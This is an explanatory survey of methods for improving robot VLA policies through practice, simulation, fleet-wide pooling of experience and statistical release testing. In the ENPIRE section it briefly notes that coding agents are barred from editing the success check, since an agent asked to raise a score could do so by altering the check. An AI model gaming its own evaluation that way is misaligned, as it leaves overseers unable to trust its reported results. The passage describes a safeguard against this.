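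The robot runs a frozen VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and training adds small corrections to its actions, much as in Res-HIL. The software uses a correction only if its estimated Q-value is higher than that of the VLA's own action. Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent. The gain was much smaller when the team removed either this check or the weighting of tasks. The robot still failed more than a quarter of the time on simple tabletop tasks, and its success rate was well below what HIL-SERL achieves on narrow skills with a person helping.

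The formula also gives the highest weight to tasks that the robot never completes, although, as with RECAP, practice without any successes teaches it almost nothing. Fang and colleagues avoid this by including only tasks that the VLA can already do some of the time. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes another solution, which is to train on other tasks first. In simulation, the starting model completed a set of long tasks in 0.4 percent of attempts. After training on three other sets of tasks, it succeeded 39 percent of the time on the long ones without having practised them. That gave it enough successes to learn from, and practice on the long tasks then raised the rate to 53.2 percent. In *InSight*, Wang, Osterberg and colleagues (2026) pursue the more ambitious goal of robots that acquire skills missing from their demonstrations.

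In a long task, the robot may need practice at only one or two stages. If a task has N stages and the robot completes stage i with probability pᵢ, its chance of completing the whole task is about

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Suppose a robot opens an earbud case 90 percent of the time and inserts each of two earbuds 40 percent of the time. It completes the task in about 14 percent of attempts (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). Practising until it always opened the case would raise this only to 16 percent, while raising the success rate of each insertion to 70 percent would bring it to 44 percent. A reward given only for completing the task would be 0 in 86 percent of attempts, including some in which the robot inserted the first earbud correctly.

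Su and colleagues built PARTS to practise such weak stages separately. A person watches the policy fail, identifies the stages responsible, and writes a specification for each that defines where it starts, what counts as success, and which movements training may adjust and by how much. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software, then turn the specification into three programs. One decides when to switch on the learned corrections, another judges whether the stage succeeded, and the third decides whether the robot can try again immediately or has to reset first. A frozen π0.5 handles the rest of the task.

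After 29 minutes of practice at plugging in a cable, a robot that moved the cable from one router to another completed the whole task in 95 percent of tests, up from 50 percent. In a LEGO-sorting task, the gripper often closed too little to hold the bricks, which were smaller than those in the demonstrations. After 17 minutes of practice at closing the gripper, the share of bricks sorted in time rose from 54 to 82 percent. These practice times count only robot movement, not resets or pauses for training.

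The earbud task was much harder. The paper's main result for its two-armed robot is a rise from 32 to 61 percent, which appears to average the rate of complete success with the earbuds and the share of LEGO bricks sorted. If so, the robot's success rate with the earbuds rose from about 10 to 40 percent, or from two to eight of 20 attempts. A person also had to pull seated earbuds out of the case because the robot could not. On the LEGO and cable tasks, the success labels needed no human help.

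PARTS outperformed three other methods that had the same amount of robot practice, but Su and colleagues ran those methods without the human corrections that two of them can normally use. One of these methods, EXPO-FT, retrains the VLA itself and ended up worse than the starting policy. It sometimes lost the ability to unplug the cable, which the robot had been good at.

PARTS can also overfit to its starting positions, because the robot saves time by starting each attempt at an earbud from nearly the same position. Su and colleagues therefore periodically train new networks on all the successes collected so far and a sample of the failures. Without this step, both insertions and the full task succeeded less often.

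With PARTS, people still have to find the weak stages. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) automates a similar diagnosis. An AI agent looks through failed attempts for the moment each went wrong, groups the failures that share a cause, and searches for a program that corrects each group. The corrected attempts then become training data for the VLA.

### Coding agents that run the whole loop

ENPIRE goes furthest in replacing the engineer. Its coding agents write the success check and the reset procedure, then do the research needed to improve the policy on real robots.

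To set up each task, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the success check must be. The agents write the check and a reset program, people assess the results, and the agents revise the code. The reset often returns the robot directly to the hardest part of the task, such as holding a pin above its hole. The system also limits where the arms can move and how hard the grippers can squeeze, so a bad attempt ends in a stall instead of a broken part.

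The agents then work without people. They read research papers, edit the training code, run the policy on the robots, and study the recordings to decide what to try next. They can't edit the success check, because an agent told to raise a score could do so by changing the check. There are eight stations, each with two arms and its own agent. The agents share code, so one can adopt a method that worked at another station. On the pin task, the most useful idea in one run was to keep the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, which added 10.8 percentage points, while many other ideas added nothing.

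Xiao and colleagues report a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. But they count an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44 percent of them would reach 99 percent in eight. The retries are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, so the figure measures recovery as well as precision. That is suitable for a pin, which the robot can pick up and try again, but would be misleading for a wine glass, which could break on a failed try.

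The agents' goal on the pin task was 50 successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 95 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of doing that in a given set of 50 attempts, so an agent that tests many versions will sometimes reach the goal by luck. A final test on new attempts would show how reliable the chosen version is.

More robots made the research faster but less efficient. Going from one robot to eight cut the research time from about 5 hours to 2 for the T-shaped block, and from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes for the pin. Total robot time for the block therefore rose from about 5 hours to 16. The agents spent more of their time reading one another's work while the robots stood idle, and their computing use rose faster than the number of robots.

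Coding agents can also get stuck. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) follows agents through 123 rounds of trying to develop new robot skills. Seven rounds between the 48th and the 58th each scored zero out of four, and the system rejected the agents' proposals. Most of the errors in those rounds concerned vision, because the target was out of view or the software picked the wrong object, so more practice at moving the arm would not have fixed them.

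### Practising in simulation instead

Some researchers would move most of this practice off the robots and into simulation. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. Vedder thinks people can't keep correcting robots on every new task until the robots are reliable enough. Vedder would instead copy real scenes into a conventional simulator, train the policy there by reinforcement learning, and put it back on the robot, and has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win.

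Simulation makes all three of the person's jobs easy. The software has the exact position of every object, so it can label success exactly. It can reset a scene instantly and start an attempt from any situation, including one in which a glass is already slipping. Simulation is also fast. Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier system that ran thousands of simulated attempts a minute, whereas FIND's robot managed 76 an hour.

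Researchers have already tried versions of this. The Robot Report describes RialTo, in which a user scans a room, loads the scan into a simulator and trains a policy there, starting from real demonstrations. *F4R* (2026) starts from the robot's failures in the real world. The system identifies the first stage that went wrong in each failed attempt, rebuilds those conditions in simulation with many variations, and trains the policy on them. The policy then goes back to the robot for another round. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) aim to improve policies for real robots without any real-world practice.

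The main objection to practising in simulation is that simulators are weakest at modelling contact between objects, which is where robots most need practice. ENPIRE provides some evidence for this. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved the T-shaped block task in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movement were less predictable. The agents worked on each version separately, so the result shows that the real task was harder but doesn't show whether a policy trained in simulation would transfer.

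Soft materials should be harder still, because a shirt can bend almost anywhere and its layers rub against each other, while six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block. Visual input from cameras also adds noise and makes the move from simulation to reality much more complicated, according to Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics (podcast page for TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, 2026).

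Simulated practice can also reward the wrong behaviour, as in the sleeve example. The label is exact only for the simulated world. If the simulator makes cloth a little too sticky, a careless grasp will succeed there and fail on the robot, but training will still favour it.

The dissertation *Embodied Intelligence from Autonomous Experience* reports that robots in simulation can learn complex skills that involve contact, without photorealistic images or enormous computing power. Skills can also carry over between simulators, though unevenly. In a different simulator with a two-armed robot, the reasoning model that learned the long tasks picked up objects in 39.9 percent of attempts, compared with 10.7 percent before training, but its success at aligning blocks rose only from 13 to 17 percent.

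The company Humanoid instead trains its robots on real production tasks. That makes sense for a factory, where one task repeats thousands of times and the real parts are already there. Simulation is more useful where real practice would be dangerous or would break things, provided that the simulator models the relevant contact well enough. Even then, engineers have to know which situations to simulate. A system like F4R learns this from failures that have already happened, so it could help prevent a household robot from breaking a glass only after a similar accident had occurred.

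## Pooling experience across a fleet

Google began pooling experience between robots years before VLAs existed. In 2018, its researchers published QT-Opt, which trained a grasping policy on attempts that several robots made in parallel, and in 2021 MT-Opt extended the approach to multiple tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, the robots in both systems collected data at their own pace, and a central computer trained one Q-function on all of it. Another project in 2023 used a fleet of mobile robots to sort waste in office buildings. The early fleets mostly learned short movements, largely from scratch. Newer fleets start from a VLA that can already do part of the job, and further training is meant to make it reliable.

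Pooling should help most with rare failures. Suppose a laundry robot folds 100 shirts a day and makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 attempts. One robot would make the mistake about every 100 days, so its engineers would wait years for enough examples to train on. A fleet of 1,000 robots would make it about ten times a day. Pooling can also reduce overfitting to one station, because a policy that serves the whole fleet can't rely on one table, lamp or camera position.

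### How robots share one policy

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, January 2026) describes the basic arrangement, which the team tested on robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Each robot runs the current policy and saves the attempt locally. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the whole recording, including any human takeover, to shared storage and notifies the learner, the central program that trains the policy. The learner trains on a mixture of new attempts and old demonstrations, and broadcasts a new version of the policy every 25 training steps. Robots switch versions only between attempts, so that no recording mixes actions from two versions.

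In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, Wang and colleagues found that a recording typically reached the learner 41 seconds after the attempt, and a new version typically reached the robots 38 seconds after its release. One robot's experience with a trapped sleeve can therefore start to influence the whole fleet within minutes, but so can a wrong success label. Nobody could test each version thoroughly at that pace.

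The learner also has to stop one task from crowding out the others. Pan and colleagues give every task equal weight, however many recordings it has. Within a task, the share of training examples that comes from new attempts is

exp(αL_new) / [exp(αL_new) + exp(L_old)]

where L_new and L_old are the policy's recent average errors on new and old data, and α is a number above 1. If α is 1.5 and the errors are 0.4 and 0.2, new attempts make up 60 percent of the examples. Training therefore concentrates on the new data while the policy still predicts them poorly. The software keeps the share between 20 and 80 percent, so the old demonstrations never drop out.

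*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, describes a fleet of 96 robots whose policy runs on cloud servers. The servers receive each robot's camera images and return its next chunk of movements. The recording of one attempt at packing a phone takes up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finishes an attempt about every four minutes. The fleet produces about 5 gigabits a second, which fits within its dedicated 30-gigabit link. A household robot working at the same rate would have to upload more than 50 megabits a second all day, more than many home connections allow.

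In a fleet this large, at least one robot usually has a fault. During a run of about seven hours, the team recorded 30 faults on 22 of the robots, such as lost network connections and low batteries. The other robots kept working instead of waiting, so faults took up only 1.3 percent of the fleet's time. When the team replayed the logs as if every update had to wait for one attempt from each robot, the fleet would have collected only 33 percent as many attempts.

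Robots lost more time to resets than to faults. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time, and most of the others were probably waiting for a person to rearrange the scene.

### From one robot to four

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues had four robots restock grocery shelves, three fold laundry and three assemble boxes, all using the same policy. People took over when necessary, and the learner trained with HG-DAgger. After three hours, the policy succeeded 94 percent of the time at restocking, 96 percent at folding and 98 percent at box assembly. HG-DAgger and RECAP both did worse without continuous updates.

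The team also reports that throughput roughly doubled, but this measure counts every finished attempt, including failures, so a policy could raise it by failing faster. That probably matters little here because the success rates are so high.

To measure the effect of fleet size, the team repeated the restocking task with one, two and four robots for 180 minutes each.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time to reach 80% |
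|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 minutes | 4.8 hours |

Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, so Pan and colleagues are generous in calling the speed-up approximately linear. A linear gain would have cut the time to 43 minutes. Total robot time rose by about two thirds.

They suggest that several robots also provide more varied experience, which reduces overfitting to one station. This experiment can't confirm that, because the larger fleets also collected more data. After 45 minutes, four robots had worked as long in total as one robot had after 180 minutes, yet they had not reached 80 percent. But the learner had also had less time to train, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from variety. The experiment does show that a company can speed up improvement by using more robots, at least up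 to four.

New attempts by the robots were much more useful than new demonstrations. A model that had seen half of the available pre-training data improved from 57.6 to 61.2 percent success after training on 80 more hours of demonstrations. Three hours of practice with the fleet, or about 12 robot-hours if all four robots took part, raised success from 57.1 to 80 percent. Unlike the demonstrations, the practice data covered this policy's own failures.

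A large pool of data therefore isn't necessarily deployment experience. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 80,000 hours of recordings from 56 Toyota robots at eight sites, but people steered the robots throughout. The team trained a VLA on 15,952 hours of these recordings and fine-tuned it for five tasks. It succeeded in 60 of 70 trials, each testing one step of a task from a prepared starting position. Such data can give a policy broad skills, but they don't include the policy's own mistakes.

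SOP worked better with HG-DAgger than with RECAP, especially at restocking. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning accurate values across so many products. They also trained RECAP's value function beforehand and did not update it as the robots worked, which may have limited RECAP's performance. Wang and colleagues set out to improve the value function.

### Predicting a range of values

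*Learning while Deploying*, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the same kind of fleet but trains with reinforcement learning. A value function is hard to learn from fleet data because the data come from different robots, people and policy versions. Similar situations can lead to very different results, and an ordinary value function averages those results into one number.

In the trapped-sleeve example, the robot pulls the sleeve free in 40 percent of the recorded cases, an action with a Q-value of 0.7. In the other 60 percent it folds immediately, an action with a Q-value of 0.2. The average is 0.4, which is not the Q-value of either action. Wang and colleagues instead train a network to predict the whole distribution of Q-values among the recorded actions, as probabilities over 201 possible values. Here the network would put 60 percent of the probability at 0.2 and 40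 percent at 0.7.

The system then takes a quantile of the distribution, the value below which a chosen fraction τ of it lies. With τ at 0.8, the quantile is 0.7, the value of the better action. This number replaces V(s′) in the training target for the Q-function. The target therefore reflects good choices by the robot from s′ onward, but the quantile never exceeds the highest estimate for an action in the data.

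A high quantile is risky if the estimates are unreliable, since it may pick out a value that is simply too high. The system therefore lowers τ when the distribution is spread out:

τ = τ₀ − 0.3u

Here u measures how spread out the probability is, from 0 if it is all on one value to 1 if it is even across all 201. The starting level τ₀ is 0.6 before deployment and 0.9 during it, and the software keeps τ within fixed limits. In the sleeve example, u is about 0.13, so τ is 0.56 before deployment, which gives a cautious value of 0.2, and 0.86 during deployment, which gives 0.7.

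Long tasks need two further adjustments. At 30 commands a second, a five-minute task has 9,000 steps, so the team sets the discount factor γ to 0.9999, which makes a success at the end worth about 0.41 at the start. The same task has 300 one-second chunks. If each update passed value back by one chunk, the value of a success would take about 300 rounds of updates to reach the beginning, so during training on old data the system passes value back ten chunks at a time.

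The other half of the method uses these values to improve the robot's movements. The software can calculate the gradient of the Q-function, which is the direction in which small changes to a chunk would raise its value fastest. The gradient might indicate, for example, that the gripper should close 2 millimetres lower. RECAP's tags contain less information because they mark a movement only as better or worse than a threshold.

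Sending the gradient back through all the steps in which the VLA generates a chunk is expensive and unstable in a large model. Wang and colleagues use a technique called Q-learning with adjoint matching to avoid this. A frozen copy of the imitation policy generates a chunk, and the software calculates the gradient at the finished chunk. From this it works out a separate correction for each generation step. The policy then learns to apply those corrections, much as it would learn from ordinary examples. Training moves it towards

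π_new(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where π_ref is the frozen policy and λ sets how cautious the change is. Suppose the frozen policy pulls the sleeve free 40 percent of the time and λ is 0.25. The new policy would then do so 83 percent of the time. An action that the frozen policy never takes would still have a probability of zero, so this method, like RECAP, is better at making good actions common than at finding new ones.

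### Four hours with 16 robots

Wang and colleagues first trained their policy on 652.5 hours of existing data. About half were demonstrations, and the rest were attempts by older policies and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. Sixteen robots, all controlled by a single policy, then worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. Four robots restocked groceries in four different ways, three brewed tea, three made juice, three mixed cocktails and three packed shoes.

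| Method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted to several tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, before the four hours | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, after the four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

For the long tasks, these numbers are step-by-step scores rather than success rates. A person scored each step as 1 if the robot did it cleanly, 0.5 if it needed a second try or made a small error, and 0 if it failed. If a robot completed each step of a six-step tea ceremony 91 percent of the time, it would finish the whole ceremony only 57 percent of the time. The real completion rate could be higher, because a step that scores 0.5 still gets done.

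The new method's lead over RECAP and HG-DAgger is also hard to interpret. Both trained on the demonstrations and on new fleet data, and RECAP had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours. But neither used the other 316 hours of existing data, which included many failures. Before its robots had collected any new data, the new method already scored 0.79 on the long tasks, slightly better than RECAP.

The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is a cleaner measure of what the fleet contributed, since the method was nearly the same before and after. That is a large gain from sixty robot-hours of experience, which is less than a tenth of the existing data. When the team replaced the learned distribution with an ordinary single value, the score after deployment was only 0.78. The robots also finished long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than with the imitation policy.

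The team did not vary the number of robots, so it is unclear how much the tea robots gained from the cocktail robots' experience, or whether three robots on one task would have done as well on their own.

### Using failures to find useful successes

In both of these systems, people could still take over and show the robots what to do. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a method called Collective Experience Learning, which lets robots keep improving without that help. The robots learn only from their own successful attempts, and use their failures to determine which parts of those attempts to study.

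When an attempt ends, an operator labels it a success or a failure. Successes go into a shared store. If the attempt failed, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searches the store for similar moments. It describes each frame by its visual features and the positions of the robot's joints. It then slides the failed clip along every successful attempt to find the best match, which is the one with the smallest average distance

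c = (1/M) Σ d(i, pᵢ)

where M is the number of frames in the clip and d(i, pᵢ) is the distance between frame i of the clip and frame pᵢ of the success. For each frame of the failure, the match moves forward one or two frames in the successful attempt, so a clip can match a success in which the same movement took up to twice as long.

The software keeps the ten best matches and extends each by a second in both directions. For example, if one robot drops a phone-box lid, the search may find ten occasions on which other robots put the lid on properly. Training then imitates those movements more often. Each action chunk in the store has a weight w, and every search changes it to

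0.88w + (the fraction of the chunk inside a matched segment)

A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the chunk lies entirely within a matched segment and falls to 0.44 otherwise. The learner therefore samples chunks with the higher weight more than three times as often as those with the lower weight. Stages that fail repeatedly come up in many searches, so they get more training.

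The paper uses a simplified model to explain why this should help. In the model, a task has separate stages, and if stage k fails with probability φₖ, the benefit of imitating one more success from that stage is proportional to φₖ². An example from a stage that fails 40 percent of the time is therefore worth 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 10 percent of the time.

The model assumes that the search picks out the stages that cause failures, which won't always be true. A robot may fail to insert a portafilter because it grasped the handle badly ten seconds earlier. The three-second clip would show only the insertion, so the robot would get more practice at inserting but none at grasping. Successful attempts can also contain clumsy movements, which the method imitates too.

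### What more robots added

The team tested the method on arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. After training on demonstrations, the policies succeeded 36.3 percent of the time on average. HG-DAgger with several robots raised this to 81 percent, and Collective Experience Learning then raised it to 97.3 percent without new demonstrations or corrections. Each figure comes from 120 attempts per task on two robots that had supplied no training data.

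The fleet still needed a lot of human work. In the 96-robot run, the robots finished 24 attempts a minute, and each attempt needed a label and a reset. If labeling and resetting took one minute per attempt, the work would occupy 24 people, or one for every four robots. That would be fewer people than HG-DAgger needs, since it requires one watching each robot, but it is still far from a fleet that improves by itself.

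The three harder tasks give the most information about fleet size. In the table, "corrections" means HG-DAgger and "own successes" means Collective Experience Learning, which started from the best HG-DAgger policy.

| Robots | Phone packing: corrections | Phone packing: own successes | Stool: corrections | Stool: own successes | Charger: corrections | Charger: own successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
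| Before training | 1.7% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 81.7% | 15.8% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | – | 1.7% | – | 0.8% | – |
| 2 | – | – | – | – | – | 40.0% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 50.8% | 80.0% | – | 59.2% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 92.5% | – | 97.5% |
| 32 | – | 92.5% | – | 93.3% | – | – |
| 64 | – | 95.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 96 | – | 98.3% | – | – | – | – |

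The policy succeeded at the stool task 63.3 percent of the time before it was trained on corrections from a single robot. Afterward, it succeeded in only two of 120 attempts on other robots. The team suspects that the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Training on corrections from four robots was enough to reverse the drop.

Corrections stopped helping much beyond eight robots, and on the stool task 16 robots did worse than eight. The team tentatively suggests that people could not monitor so many robots well. More correction data might still have helped, because a policy trained on the combined data from all the phone-packing runs reached 79.2 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for the 16-robot run alone.

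Learning from the robots' own successes kept improving as the fleet grew, but with small fleets it made the policy worse. With eight robots, success fell from 81.7 to 75 percent on the stool and from 79.2 to 70.8 percent on packing phones. A small fleet may collect too few successes to match the variety of its failures, in which case the search returns examples that don't fit and the policy narrows towards those few successes.

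Pooling successful attempts is not enough to improve a policy, and can even harm it. In an experiment with 16 robots packing phones, the policy's success rate fell from 79.2 percent to 64.2 percent when the team turned off the search and imitated all successes equally. The full method reached 86.7 percent when the team sent out new versions every 500 training steps, but only 75 percent when it sent them out every 100.

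The largest fleet's result should be read with the same caution as SOP's. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected about six times as much data as 16. Sixteen robots working six times as long might have done as well. Failures also fell only from six in 120 attempts with 64 robots to two in 120 with 96, a difference that could be due to chance.

### An uneven comparison

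*Learning from Fleet Experience* also compares its method, Collective Experience Learning, with two others that the team ran itself. Across the five tasks, Collective Experience Learning averaged 97.3 percent, RECAP averaged 85.8 percent, and RLT, in which a small policy edits a frozen VLA, averaged 85 percent. Both RECAP and RLT were allowed human corrections, so Collective Experience Learning looks clearly better.

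The amounts of data were very different, however. RLT had one robot and 30 to 100 attempts per task, fewer than the 400 to 1,000 its developers used. RECAP had one round of training instead of several, with 458 new attempts at packing phones. The 96-robot fleet made 9,834 attempts.

With only one robot and about 40 attempts at packing phones, RLT reached 85 percent. Collective Experience Learning reached 86.7 percent with 16 robots, which would have made around 1,600 attempts if they worked at the same pace as the larger fleet. But a person was correcting RLT about 40 percent of the time, so the two methods learned from different kinds of experience. A fair test would give each method the same robots and the same hours of human work. Until someone runs one, Collective Experience Learning's result shows that a large fleet can improve a policy without new corrections, but not that this is the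 most efficient way to use the fleet.

### Fleets with paying customers

Companies have begun to pool data from robots at work, but they publish much less detail. *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, a February 2026 post on Physical Intelligence's website, includes reports from two of the company's partners. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in laundromats and other businesses around San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. At both companies, remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck.

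Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the pre-training of its π0.6 model. Compared with a version pre-trained without them, the new model needed 50 percent fewer interventions per load of laundry and had 42 percent fewer runs of repeated missed grasps. Adding Ultra's data raised the number of items Ultra's robots packed per hour. One of these robots worked a full shift with 96.4 percent autonomy. If autonomy means the share of time without human control, as in Weave's figures, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

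These results came from imitation, not reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence trained the models on the partners' recordings and then used supervised fine-tuning, without rewards or a value function. The post doesn't distinguish recordings made on the job from demonstrations made for training. But Ultra says that its interventions continually produce data for the next model, so at least part of the loop is running commercially.

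The reports are valuable because the customers' clothes and orders vary far more than the objects in most experiments. But the partners wrote them about their own products, and the post omits the number of loads Weave counted. A 50 percent reduction might be from ten interventions to five or from two to one, and only the second would let one person look after many robots.

A similar, more recent figure comes from *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026), which reported in July that the warehouse robotics company Nomagic had used a VLA to halve the human interventions its robots caused. That figure measures the effect of the whole model, so it doesn't show what pooled experience contributed.

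### Same robots, familiar tasks

The controlled experiments covered a much narrower range of conditions than a commercial fleet would meet. Each used only one AgiBot model. Even robots of the same model differ slightly. Takanami and colleagues had to correct joint-sensor errors in individual Toyota robots because the errors made policies drift. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs, although all were using the same policy as it improved. The final policy then succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts on each of the two held-out robots. That is encouraging, but a customer whose robot is like the two that mostly failed might get much worse results.

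The tasks were also familiar. Pan and colleagues tested restocking with 40 products, all from the more than 500 in the pre-training data, and the robots typically practised with about 70 percent of them during the run. In the T-shirt test with the held-out robots, the shirts came in the same three colours as in training and started flat on the table. Wang and colleagues varied the products, shelves and instructions more widely, but had already collected 26 to 180 hours of data on each task.

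A household fleet would have no such list of tasks. Suppose a robot tears a silk blouse, and no robot in the fleet has ever folded one. Collective Experience Learning would still retrieve the ten most similar successes, perhaps with cotton shirts, and train the policy to imitate them more often. This might make the policy handle silk more roughly. The feedback argument holds only if corrections also work in such cases, and none of these experiments tested one.

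Homes also make the data harder to collect. Robots' cameras record people, and Takanami and colleagues blurred 8.6 percent of their videos before releasing the dataset. Some customers will probably refuse to share recordings. The shared policy would still control their robots, but it would learn nothing from failures that happen only in their homes.

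## Testing an updated policy before release

When a whole fleet shares one policy, a bad update reaches every robot. More training can make performance worse. RECAP's first round of practice lowered throughput at box assembly, and small fleets sometimes ended up with a worse policy than they started with. A company therefore has to compare each new version with the old one, both on the failures that prompted the update and on the jobs the robots already did well.

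### A fair comparison

Two versions of a policy are harder to compare on real robots than in a simulator, where both can start from exactly the same scene. On a real table, a shirt never lies the same way twice, and the light and the grippers change from week to week. *CLIFT* (2026), which describes a way to specialise one of Google's robot models, warns that such variation can easily outweigh the real difference between two methods. The team therefore tested every version from the same few starting layouts: six for packing a box, ten for inserting a cup and five for handing over a plate. These test attempts also became training data for the next round. This saves robot time, but after one round the policy has trained on the layouts used to test it. A company that works this way needs a second set of layouts that it never trains on.

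The Toyota Research Institute used stricter controls in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Operators arranged each scene to match a picture laid over the live camera image. Every policy then attempted that scene, in random order, before the operator set up the next one. This spread the effects of gripper wear or changing light across all the policies. The operators didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't favour the new one when a result was doubtful. Each policy made 50 attempts per task and condition.

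People still make mistakes when they score attempts. A second group rechecked about 27 percent of the recordings and disagreed with the original success label in 2.3 percent of those. That hardly matters for a policy that succeeds half of the time, the difficulty the Toyota team aimed for. For a policy that succeeds 98 percent of the time, wrong labels would be about as common as failures.

### Other robots, objects and places

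A policy that scores well on the robots that supplied its training data may do worse on others. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives separate results for its two held-out robots, which were the same model. One policy for plugging in a phone charger succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts on the first robot and 28 of 60 on the second, a difference hidden by the average of 59 percent. Testing on two robots can reveal such differences, but it can't show how much results would vary across a thousand customers' robots.

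Small changes to the objects can matter even more. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a spill-cleaning policy. It succeeded 80 percent of the time with a white towel and a short blue mug like those in its training data, but 28 percent with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

Engineers can't test every combination of conditions. Five camera positions, five table heights, five wordings of the instruction and five starting positions already make 625 combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) says that typical tests involve fewer than 15 attempts and can miss critical failures. It proposes using the results so far to choose which conditions to test next, and checks this approach with more than 700 recorded real attempts at each of three tasks.

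A policy can also be tested in many places at once. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on tasks and scenes they chose themselves, rather than in one standard set-up. The 4,284 attempts produced a more accurate ranking than conventional testing at a central site. A company could similarly reserve a few customer sites for testing and keep their recordings out of the training data.

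### What a test score can prove

The final phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, or 98.3 percent. Its true success rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 120 attempts would probably give a different count. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that about 95 percent of repeated tests would produce a range containing the true rate.

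The paper uses the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p at 0.983 and n at 120, the interval is (0.9993 ± 0.0279)/1.032, or about 94.1 to 99.5 percent. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper end at an impossible 100.6 percent.

A business that packs 1,000 phones a day could therefore expect about 5 to 59 failures a day. This range assumes that the business's robots and phones resemble those in the test, because the interval accounts only for chance variation under the same conditions.

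If a test has no failures at all, there is a shortcut. A policy with failure rate f gets through n independent attempts without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n

If an updated policy completes 120 test attempts without a failure, the result rules out only failure rates above about 2.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. The 96-robot fleet, which finished 24 attempts a minute, could complete these in about 21 hours. If each attempt took a person one minute to reset and label, the test would also require 500 hours of work. A single failure would raise the number of attempts needed to about 47,000. The policy also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once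 in 20,000 attempts would complete 30,000 without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Because the result applies to one version of the policy, the test has to be repeated after each update.

Ordinary release tests provide almost no evidence about rare failures that cause harm, such as breaking a glass near someone's hand. If a policy does this once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 120 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

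Engineers can learn more from each test by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a glass starts to slip in one of every 100 attempts, and they begin 300 tests with a glass already slipping. If the robot never breaks one, the upper bound on breakage is 1 percent of slips, or one in 10,000 attempts overall. This takes 300 tests instead of 30,000, but the result depends on knowing how often glasses slip in customers' homes and on staging realistic slips. The method also doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to test.

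### Deciding whether the new version is better

Large improvements are easy to confirm. When Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy, with success rates of 56 and 92 percent, about 20 attempts with each were enough to tell them apart. Two VLAs that put a carrot on a plate 68 and 76 percent of the time were still indistinguishable after 100 attempts each. If those were the true rates, a confident decision would take about 500 attempts. Many updates to a policy that already works well will change its success rate by a similarly small amount.

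Conventional statistical tests don't allow an engineer to run a few more attempts after a promising but inconclusive result and check again, because every extra check raises the chance of finding a false improvement. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by accounting for them in advance. The version in the towel study, called STEP, spreads the permitted risk of error over the whole test. With a 5 percent limit and at most 500 attempts per policy, each step can use 0.01 percentage points of that risk.

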